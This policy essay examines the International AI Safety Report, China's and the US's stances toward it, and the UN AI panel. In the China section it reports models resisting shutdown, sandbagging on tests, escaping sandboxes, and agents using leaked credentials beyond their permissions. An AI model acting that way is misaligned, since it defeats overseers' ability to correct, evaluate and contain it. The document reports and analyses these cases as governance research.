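Bengio and colleagues define autonomy as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. Manipulation can undermine it by giving people motives that are not their own. People can also lose autonomy by losing the skills they need to make decisions or the freedom to act on them. If many people lose these skills, this could contribute to "passive" loss of control, because people who cannot judge an AI system's work cannot oversee it. Bengio and colleagues call such effects highly speculative.

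The most concrete evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Three months after clinicians began using AI to help find tumours during colonoscopies, their ability to find tumours without it had dropped by 6%. The study was observational, so something else may have changed in those months. In a separate study of 666 people, heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a critical thinking questionnaire. Participants rated themselves, however, and people who dislike difficult thinking may use AI more.

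Experiments have found evidence of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it properly. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer errors if corrections took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Researchers had seen the same tendency in aviation long before chatbots, but the number of everyday decisions it can affect may be new. In another experiment, people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested.

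The findings on AI companions, chatbots that people use for emotional contact, are the most mixed. Some of these apps have tens of millions of users. Several studies link heavy use to loneliness and less contact with other people, but others found that chatbots reduced loneliness or had no measurable effect. Lonely people may also be more likely to seek out a companion. The executive summary of the 2026 edition mentions only the increased loneliness, although the full section covers the other results too.

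OpenAI's data suggest that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users (roughly a million people) show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and 0.07% (about 490,000) show signs of psychosis or mania. These numbers do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health condition, but some research suggests that they can reinforce delusions in people who are already vulnerable.

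Longer studies and better access to companies' data would help to separate cause from effect. Measuring how much autonomy people had lost would still be hard, because researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in dealings with AI. Someone who lets an AI system plan a holiday has given up a decision, but may have done so freely to save time for something more important. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that this complicates any remedy, because people often hand work to AI for convenience, and making them do it themselves would limit their choices in order to protect their autonomy.

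## China's part in the report

China is the strongest AI power on the Expert Advisory Panel now that the United States has no nominee there. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), a China Daily article on the report's 2026 edition, states that Chinese developers accounted for 24.2% of the notable AI models of 2024 and that some of their open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The report's claim to reach across rival countries therefore depends largely on China's participation, which is small and commits the Chinese government to almost nothing.

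### The Chinese contributors

The Chinese government nominated Yi Zeng for the interim report and the first full report. In July 2023 Zeng had already told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term, and that people had given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. Unlike the United States, which nominated an official, China chose one of its best-known voices on AI risk.

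It is less clear who held China's seat when the 2026 edition came out. Bengio and colleagues listed only the nominating countries, including China, and referred readers to a website for the members' names. The UK government's list of the panel advising Bengio still included Zeng on 4 July 2025, around the end of the planning phase for that edition, so Zeng probably held the seat for at least the early work.

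The Chinese government did not choose the other Chinese contributors. Bengio picked two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing as senior advisers to both full reports: Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, is the only member of the 2026 edition's writing group from an organisation based in China.

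Chinese companies have become less involved. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer of open models, reviewed the draft of the first full report. None of the 18 companies that reviewed the 2026 draft is Chinese, although two, Naver and LG AI Research, are South Korean. Bengio and colleagues don't explain whether Zhipu declined or wasn't invited. No Chinese developer therefore reviewed the 2026 edition's section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, even though these models are a Chinese speciality.

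### What the nomination commits the government to

At Bletchley Park, the Chinese government promised to support an independent report, and it made no further commitment by nominating an expert. Zeng, as the member, has the duty to share and promote the findings in China, so the government can still reject a sentence about loss of control that Zeng accepted.

Zeng does have a platform in China. In January 2026 People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), a dialogue between Zeng and one of the newspaper's commentators (Peng and Zeng, 2026). It introduced Zeng as a researcher and the head of a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. The newspaper's editors evidently consider superintelligence a respectable subject, but the dialogue is not a statement of government policy.

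No Chinese official seems to have commented publicly on the report's findings, and state media have mostly used it to present China as a cooperative power. Xu's article covered a Washington seminar on the 2026 edition and emphasised the need for international coordination, China's own risk framework, and voluntary safety commitments by 17 Chinese companies. Xu also wrote that more than 30 countries and organisations, including China, had "nominated or supported" all of the 100-odd experts, but governments and international organisations nominated only the panel. The article doesn't mention loss of control. Xu did repeat a less flattering point, the warning that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, which applies to China's most successful models.

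The arrangement suits the Chinese government well, because it sees the drafts early through its nominee and can cite its participation as proof of good faith. But having taken part, it would now struggle to dismiss the report as a purely Western product.

### How China sorts the risks

China has its own list of AI risks, which is better evidence of official thinking than a nominee's silence. The first version was TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity and works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It published a second version in September 2025 and a third, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026. Research institutes and companies helped draft the third version, according to the official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

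Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, described the framework in CCTV News' *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) as a yardstick that regulators can use to judge a company's conduct. So although the framework is not law, Chinese companies have more reason to read it than the International AI Safety Report.

TC260 also uses three categories, but they don't match malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, such as unreliable models, poor data and insecure chips. Application risks arise when people use AI, whether they misuse it or it goes wrong. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment and ethics. The first version of the framework had only the first two categories, and TC260 added derivative risks in 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a newsletter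 on Chinese standards for European readers.

| Concern | International AI Safety Report | China's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Malicious use (biological and chemical) | Application risk (nuclear as well) |
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Application risk |
| False answers | Malfunction | Inherent risk |
| Models that deceive testers or resist shutdown | Malfunction, under loss of control | Inherent risk |
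| AI escaping human control altogether | Malfunction, under loss of control | Derivative risk |
| Job losses | Systemic risk | Derivative risk |
| Energy use | Systemic risk in 2025, left out in 2026 | Derivative risk |
| AI-made political content | Malicious use, as manipulation of opinion | Application risk, including a threat to ideological security |
| Disruption of the traditional social order | No equivalent | Application risk in 2024; effects on social structure are now a derivative risk |
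| Loss of access to foreign chips and software | No equivalent | Inherent risk, under supply-chain security |

The two documents match most closely on misuse. Both cover AI that makes hacking easier for people with little skill and AI that helps with weapons. The first two versions of China's framework included the spread of knowledge about nuclear as well as biological and chemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

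They also overlap closely on the behaviour that could lead to loss of control. In the 2026 version, TC260 warned that a model pursuing a task may obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. It gave three examples from industry reports. Some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, some performed worse on purpose when they recognised a test, and some broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. The first two resemble laboratory results that Bengio and colleagues reviewed. The third fits the Hugging Face breach, although TC260 named no company.

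The Chinese framework splits this subject across all three categories. When the analyst's agent finds a leaked password and uses it, TC260 could treat this as an inherent risk, because the model departed from what its user expected, or as an application risk, because the agent exceeded its permissions. If such agents ever permanently escaped human control, that would be a derivative risk. Bengio and colleagues put all of this under malfunctions. The Chinese framework separates faults that engineers can already observe from a loss of control that nobody has seen, though neither arrangement shows how likely that loss is.

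TC260 also grades risks, which the International AI Safety Report does not. Since 2025, TC260 has used five levels, from "low" to "extremely serious", based on where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is. The report's contributors would probably have struggled to agree on such a scale, because they disagree widely about loss of control.

### Ideology, social order and foreign technology

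The two lists differ most on state security. In the 2024 version, TC260 said AI-generated content could threaten ideological security. Even a true statement can do this if the Party doesn't want people to read it. TC260 also worried that AI would change attitudes to work, having children and education in ways that unsettle the traditional social order. Bengio and colleagues also cover manipulation of opinion, but they are concerned about people being deceived or losing the ability to choose for themselves.

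The same difference affects some of the technical entries. TC260 lists the risk that an attacker could get a model to produce "illegal information". British and Chinese engineers could use the same method to stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, but in China illegal information also includes some political speech. The two countries can therefore agree that models need reliable filters and still disagree about what to filter.

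The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the title of the framework could equally refer to preventing accidents or protecting the state. English-speaking researchers often treat these as separate fields. A Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* may mean both, but an English translator has to pick one.

The entry on supply chains is openly political. In it, TC260 accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopoly and export controls to cut off chips, software and services, plainly meaning the United States, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China. The first full report covered two related subjects, the global divide in AI research and market concentration, but blamed no government for either. The harm in the Chinese entry also comes from having too little AI, rather than from AI that does damage. Someone who thinks export controls slow a dangerous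 race would count them as a safeguard, so the two governments disagree about whether the same policy raises or lowers the risk.

### What Chinese authorities have said about loss of control

Chinese official documents mentioned loss of control well before the 2026 incidents, according to Reuters' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026). In 2024 TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. In 2025 it added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

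The 2026 version is more concrete about how this could happen. In its preface, TC260 wrote that AI had begun to accelerate its own progress by improving itself, and that the speed and direction of this progress might exceed what people can foresee and control. This reasoning is close to that of Western researchers who expect loss of control, and it comes from a standards committee rather than campaigners. TC260 also called for research into common rules for catastrophic risks.

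Senior politicians have used milder language. In a speech at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control". He also compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to Xinhua's commentary *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026). The commentary added that without reins the horse could turn wild and escape its rider.

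The strongest warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. This goes further than the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, in which Bengio and colleagues saw only early signs of the relevant capabilities, but the essay was written after the Hugging Face breach. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language the strongest on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

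The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power networks, and military AI. Qing Yuan gave much more space to inequality between countries and to the conduct of "individual countries" that restrict exports and form exclusive clubs. Qing Yuan blamed this conduct for a loss of trust that makes joint risk assessment difficult. In a summary of the essay's proposals, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) recommended that governments start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and that each state be free to choose how it regulates AI. If governments follow that order, they will reach loss of control late, although Qing Yuan found it the most alarming danger.

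Some of these statements have led to practical measures. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. A foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August that China was accelerating research into a broader AI law, and the state planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up the legislation.

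### Joint statements by Chinese and Western researchers

Chinese scientists have gone further than their government in statements signed with foreign colleagues. The conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023, include Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Stuart Russell. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its developers.

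These are prohibitions, which the International AI Safety Report could not include because it makes no recommendations. They show that prominent researchers in both countries can agree on policy as well as evidence. But they are weak as independent confirmation of the report, because four of the conveners also serve as its Chair or senior advisers.

The Singapore Consensus drew on a wider group of more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, who met in Singapore in April 2025 to set priorities for technical research on AI safety. They sorted the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The organisers, who also included Bengio and Zhang, used the International AI Safety Report as a starting point. They looked for subjects on which rivals would gain from sharing results, much as competing aircraft makers gain from fewer crashes.

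The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists participants from Huawei, Ant Group and ByteDance, as well as from Tsinghua, Fudan University and Shanghai AI Lab. It also lists staff from Meta and Microsoft, and Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report. No Chinese company had reviewed that report a few months earlier, but some were willing to discuss safety research internationally. Contributing to a research agenda commits a company to less than reviewing a report on risks does, because the company can support better tests without admitting that its own models are dangerous.

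### Whether shared words reflect shared priorities

Sceptics doubt that the Chinese government gives catastrophic risk much weight. The Qiushi essay did not call for slower development, and jacquesthibs noted that some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. In the 2026 framework, TC260 called promoting innovation the "first priority", although it also called preventing risk the starting point and goal of its work. Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

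China's response to American proposals supports this reading. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a worldwide agreement on the pace of frontier AI, which would need China's cooperation. The analyst Lian Jye Su told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times that the Chinese government worries less about rogue agents than about people using AI to tear society apart (*AI Armageddon looks different from China*, 2026). In the same week Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that American models threatened the country's critical infrastructure, rather than humanity.

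Shared vocabulary can also help a government sound responsible, which benefits one that wants to lead new international bodies, such as the AI cooperation organisation China has founded in Shanghai. An expert quoted by China Daily said the 2025 framework aligned China with international norms and responded to "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI". After meeting Xi in November, President Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", but China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

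Diplomacy does not fully explain China's statements about AI risk. Qiushi is written in Chinese for Party officials, so it would be an unlikely place for a message meant to reassure foreigners. TC260's examples of models that evade shutdown and cheat on tests are more specific than a diplomatic gesture would require, and regulators have already issued guidance to companies that addresses part of the concern. A government could also fear losing control of AI and still refuse a pause proposed by an American company, because it suspects the pause would leave it permanently behind.

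*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a private meeting in July 2026 thought views of AI risk were moving closer together across international forums, partly because of the International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel's work. As the title suggests, the US and Chinese governments were building rival institutions at the same time.

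The evidence supports the claim that Chinese authorities recognise loss of control as a possible catastrophe and describe it in much the same terms as the International AI Safety Report. It does not show how much growth or political control they would give up to prevent it. A serious incident at a Chinese company would reveal more about this than another statement. Such an incident is easy to imagine, because in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, called for direct channels through which companies and researchers in both countries could share safety information. If those channels existed, Chinese regulators would have to decide whether to tell foreign researchers about a failure that embarrassed a national champion.

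## The United States and the 2026 edition

The United States gave up its seat on the Expert Advisory Panel for the 2026 edition, which it had held since the interim report. It was the only country to leave the panel between the two full editions, and China kept its seat. Nothing on the public record shows that American officials disputed any particular finding, although the withdrawal looks like the clearest case of a government rejecting the International AI Safety Report.

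### From Khan to an empty seat

Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department sat on the panel for the interim report and the first full report. Work on the full report ended about six weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, so Khan's participation reflected Biden administration policy.

The new administration did not immediately withdraw from the panel advising Bengio. On 4 July 2025, the UK government's list of panel members named a new American member, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel for AI and technology at the Commerce Department. The same list showed Australia and the Philippines as "awaiting nomination", so British officials could have marked the American seat as empty but did not.

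The UK government published the first Key Update in October 2025 and the second in late November. Both gave the number of countries on the panel as 30. Neither names the countries, but the total matches the old membership, which included the United States. By 3 February 2026 the total was 29. Unless the updates repeated an old figure, the United States left in the ten weeks before the 2026 edition's publication.

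On the day the 2026 edition came out, TIME reported that the Trump administration had "declined to sign off" on it. Bengio confirmed this to the magazine and said the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. Nobody has published that feedback. The Commerce Department did not respond to TIME's request for comment, and no official American explanation seems to have appeared since.

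Bengio's foreword describes what had changed since the previous edition but doesn't mention the American absence. He also didn't raise it in a launch-day interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, although he argued there that an international agreement on AI was in the "rational interest of various countries".

### Twenty-nine countries

The 2026 panel has nominees from 29 countries and three international organisations, according to Bengio and colleagues' abstract. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced a panel from "more than 30 countries and international organisations". This is correct only as a combined total, but can easily be read as more than 30 countries plus some organisations.

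The mistake matters a little more than most rounding errors, because a panel of "over 30 countries" sounds as though nobody had left.

### What there was to decline

Panel members do not sign the findings, and the 2026 edition describes the panel's role as "technical feedback only". The front matter of the January 2025 edition has no such statement. The statement was already in the first Key Update in October 2025, when the panel still had 30 countries by the official count, so it was not a response to the American departure.

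The United States' refusal was probably a refusal to be listed as a nominating country. The design of the new list may have made being listed a bigger step than before. The first full report printed each member's name and employer beside the country, so readers could see that one Commerce Department official had given advice. The 2026 edition lists only countries and organisations, so "United States" on its own would look much more like a government's approval.

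The choice of nominee also made it harder for Washington to distance itself from the report. Panel members have a duty to promote the findings. A researcher such as China's Yi Zeng can do this without speaking for the government, but Warren was a government lawyer, and an administration that disliked the project could hardly let one of its own officials promote it.

A willing government has to do little to take part. Australia's seat was vacant in July 2025, but the country later nominated Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national science agency. Its industry department now presents the edition by Bengio and colleagues on its website, with Zhu's name. Neither step commits Australia to any of the edition's findings.

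American researchers and companies stayed involved after the American government left. At least nine of the 24 senior advisers to the 2026 edition have posts at American universities or research institutes, and the writing group includes people from Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. IBM, Hugging Face and the large American AI developers reviewed the draft. The government's departure therefore had little effect on the scientific content. However, the absence of printed objections in this edition is no longer evidence of the American government's views.

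### Paris, the UN and New Delhi

The refusal came a year after a more public one at the February 2025 summit in France, which followed those at Bletchley Park and Seoul. Days before the summit, the new administration cancelled the trips of Commerce Department officials, including staff of the US AI Safety Institute, according to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). White House science advisers went instead, led by Vice President JD Vance.

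The United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration, which called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe. Vance said that regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*. He also warned that partnerships with "authoritarian" regimes never pay off in the long term. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* interpreted this as a jibe at the Chinese government.

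Britain didn't sign the declaration either, but it continued to run most of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, and a British minister signed a foreword to the next edition. So a government can refuse to sign a summit declaration and still support the report, because a declaration commits its signatories to a view of how countries should develop AI, while the report summarises research.

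The administration rejected global governance of AI at the UN in September 2025 and again at the summit in New Delhi in February 2026, about two weeks after the second full report came out. "We totally reject global governance of AI," said Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, according to SpaceDaily. He argued that "bureaucracies and centralised control" would hold back the adoption of AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) offered "real AI sovereignty" as the alternative, which in practice meant that allies would build their own capacity with American technology.

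| Date | The American seat on the panel | American policy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Khan appears in the first full report | Trump takes office |
| February 2025 | | Refusal of the Paris declaration |
| July 2025 | Warren is on the list of members | |
| September 2025 | | Rejection of global AI governance at the UN |
| October and November 2025 | The Key Updates still count 30 countries | |
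| February 2026 | No American nominee | Rejection of global AI governance in New Delhi |

The order of events makes it harder to explain the departure as a simple result of this policy. Warren was still on the list five months after the Paris refusal, and the panel still had its full number of countries two months after the statement at the UN.

### Why the government declined

The change of administration must be part of the explanation, since the Biden administration had taken part without known difficulty. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because someone filled Khan's seat after Trump took office. A general loss of interest in AI safety doesn't explain it either. Lawfare describes how the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, moved from safety concerns back to messages about prosperity, but the other six members all still have nominees on the 2026 panel.

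Of the possible explanations, an objection to international bodies best fits the administration's own statements. In January 2026, weeks before publication, the United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. But the report, unlike a governing body, sets no rules and gives foreign governments no power to overrule the United States. Officials may not have cared about this difference. The UN nominates a member of the report's panel, and in his foreword Bengio presents the report as a complement to the UN scientific panel. Someone looking for examples of global AI governance could easily have taken the report for one, given the word "International" in its title and China among the nominating countries.

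Bengio's account gives some support to the remaining explanation, that the United States objected to the content. Officials who rejected the whole report had little reason to comment on drafts, and one would expect a refusal at the last stage if they had asked for changes and not got them. However, the people who commented may not have made the decision. A Commerce Department lawyer could have sent detailed corrections for months before a more senior official, who had read none of the drafts, ended the arrangement.

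The 2026 edition had also dropped bias and the environment as separate topics, which should have made it easier for this administration to accept. But Vance's speech points to a broader objection that editing could not have resolved. A long list of dangers helps people who want regulation, even if the report recommends none.

On current evidence, dislike of international bodies is the most likely main reason, and an objection to the content is possible but undocumented. The American comments on the drafts would help settle the question. Requests to remove particular findings would indicate disagreement about the science, while requests mostly to change the description of the panel and its members' role would indicate an objection to the institution.

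### American testing of frontier models

Within four months the US government was itself restricting advanced AI. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, announced that a task force from several agencies would test leading models before release. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called this a sharp reversal of the earlier hands-off policy.

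Trump cancelled a signing event for an executive order on AI, planned for 21 May, because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China, PBS reported. He signed a version on 2 June without a ceremony. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, as the order is titled, opens with a promise not to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation".

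The order told federal agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners that the developer and the government choose together. The order rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

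In practice the government went further, and later in June it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the move chaotic. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 on 30 June, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the American approach as volatile. OpenAI meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government had vetted. RANE (2026) reported that the company did so under pressure from the administration, and OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only.

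American officials would not have done this if they thought warnings about AI and hacking were exaggerated. On cyberattacks, at least, they now act as though the danger is real, and perhaps more urgent than the 2026 edition suggested in February.

Officials may not have agreed in February. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview's leap in hacking ability only in April, and that new evidence may have changed their minds. The order's tests concern only one of the eight risks that the 2026 edition covers, so they are no evidence of what the administration thinks about job losses or human autonomy, and little evidence of what it thinks about loss of control.

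Even on hacking, the Commerce Department's approach in June differed from the report's. A ban on foreign users makes sense if the danger depends on who has the model, but it would not stop an agent from breaking into a company's systems while working for an American customer. The report would class such a break-in as a malfunction.

### Who assesses the risks, and who sees the results

The sharper disagreement is about openness. The framework met its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, despite an agreement they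 had reached in September after a lawsuit (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

Suppose the classified tests show that a new model can shut down a power company's control systems without human help. The developer and a few American agencies would know. The next International AI Safety Report could not cite the result, and a panel member from India or Brazil could not ask how the testers had reached it. If the tests instead showed that the published evidence overstates the danger, the report's writers would not learn that either.

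Secrecy has some justification. A developer that knows the test questions can train a model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed account of what a model can attack may help attackers. But these reasons apply much more to the test questions and results than to the framework's basic rules.

The administration has not refused to discuss AI risks with other governments. In June 2026 a senior State Department official said that conversations with allies were continuing and that coordinating on "real-world harms" could be useful (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). Tanner and colleagues reported that a White House adviser spoke at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI in July, mostly about adoption and economic growth.

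In September the United States and China set up what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", a term he dislikes. The Chinese version of the agreement refers to AI. In both versions, the governments promise an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

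Vance had warned in Paris against partnerships with authoritarian regimes, but the administration evidently did not object to discussing AI risks with China. In a bilateral dialogue, each government controls what it reveals, and no independent scientist writes the conclusions. This suggests that Washington objects mainly to who assesses the risks, at least on hacking and serious incidents.

The State Department official's phrase "real-world harms" may also reflect a disagreement over content. The International AI Safety Report discusses at length harms that have not yet happened, because proof may come too late. If the administration wanted to coordinate only on demonstrated harms, it would be rejecting that reasoning. But the administration's own framework asks for access to models before their release, when they have not yet harmed anyone outside the company.

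## The UN scientific panel and its different categories

The UN General Assembly appointed the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI nine days after the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report came out without an American nominee. The panel is a second international body that reviews research on AI, and has 40 members from 37 countries. It covers more subjects than the International AI Safety Report and gives its chairs less power over the text. If the panel reaches the same conclusions about severe risks despite these differences, those conclusions will seem less likely to result from the first report's design.

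### How the UN chose the members

The General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The panel's task is to publish one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, without prescribing policy. It can add short briefs on particular subjects, as it did in September 2026 after the breach of Hugging Face. The resolution excludes military uses of AI, so the panel cannot assess autonomous weapons.

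The UN selects the members of its panel, whereas governments each choose a member of the Expert Advisory Panel. The UN invited applications in autumn 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries. Three UN bodies reviewed them, and Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 people, considering their expertise, region and gender, as well as nominations from governments. No country can have more than two members, and the United States, China and Germany each have two. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. At their first meeting, in March 2026, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

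The General Assembly approved the whole list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States had let the founding resolution pass without a vote six months earlier. This time it asked for a recorded vote, and it and Paraguay voted against the list. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She also objected to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members, and said her country would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, Newsday reported.

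Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia, citing his links to a state-owned bank and other Russian institutions. The UN's account of the meeting gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or for Tunisia's abstention. The panel had not yet produced any findings, so neither the objections nor the 117 votes in favour were judgments on what it later wrote.

The US vote against the UN panel's list of members had little practical effect. Two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, kept their places on the panel. By contrast, when the US government left the Expert Advisory Panel, it lost its seat.

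### How the panel settles its text

The founding resolution set no rules of procedure because governments could not agree on them, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations. The bloc wanted governments to be able to give the panel administrative guidance and to have a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The panel therefore had to write its own rules. At the February vote, Britain urged the panel's members to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it.

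Bengio described the procedure to the General Assembly on 19 June (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members joined seven working groups, and anyone could read another group's drafts or attend its meetings. An editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions about the text. Every member then had time to read the whole report and decide whether to sign off on it. No member could veto the majority's view. A member who refused to sign off could have the disagreement printed at the end of the report, but nobody did.

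So the majority settles the wording on the UN panel, whereas the Chair does in the International AI Safety Report. A lone dissenter on the panel can publish an objection but cannot stop the text, which is about the same power as under the 2024 rules for the earlier report. But the lack of dissent is slightly better evidence of agreement on the UN panel, because its members wrote the report themselves and each had to decide whether to approve it.

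It is less clear what the members approved. At the launch on 1 July, Ressa called the text "the minimum we all agree on", according to a United Nations transcript. The disclaimer in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) makes the weaker claim of "a broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The disclaimer is the safer guide, since a member could approve the whole report while doubting a particular sentence.

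Ressa also described the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who have to agree "build toward the center". That is true for members who wanted stronger warnings, but a compromise also leaves out the doubts of members who wanted weaker ones. For them, the text may be closer to the strongest warning they would support.

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the panel for smoothing over disagreement that its mandate requires it to document. They also objected that the preliminary report does not explain what counts as consensus or how the panel handles minority positions. Bengio's speech to the General Assembly answers part of this complaint, but published rules would answer it better.

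The panel has no fixed scale of confidence either. Its clearest statement of uncertainty is a list of seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". They include effects on jobs and productivity, non-state groups' use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons, environmental costs, and whether existing ways of governing AI are effective.

### Seven domains and three categories

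The panel wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half, using data up to May 2026. It divided its findings into seven domains, one for each working group.

| UN panel's domain | Closest subjects in the International AI Safety Report | What the UN panel adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | Capabilities (outside the three risk categories) | Little |
| Societal applications: science, health, education and agriculture | A short passage on benefits | Evidence of benefits and the conditions for them |
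| Economic implications | Systemic risks: jobs | Productivity, taxation and who receives the gains |
| Security, systems and environmental implications | Malicious use: cyberattacks and weapons; malfunctions: loss of control | The environment, which the 2026 edition left out |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Malicious use: manipulation of opinion | Surveillance, discrimination and access to justice |
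| Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Systemic risks: human autonomy; malicious use: fake content | Languages and children's rights |
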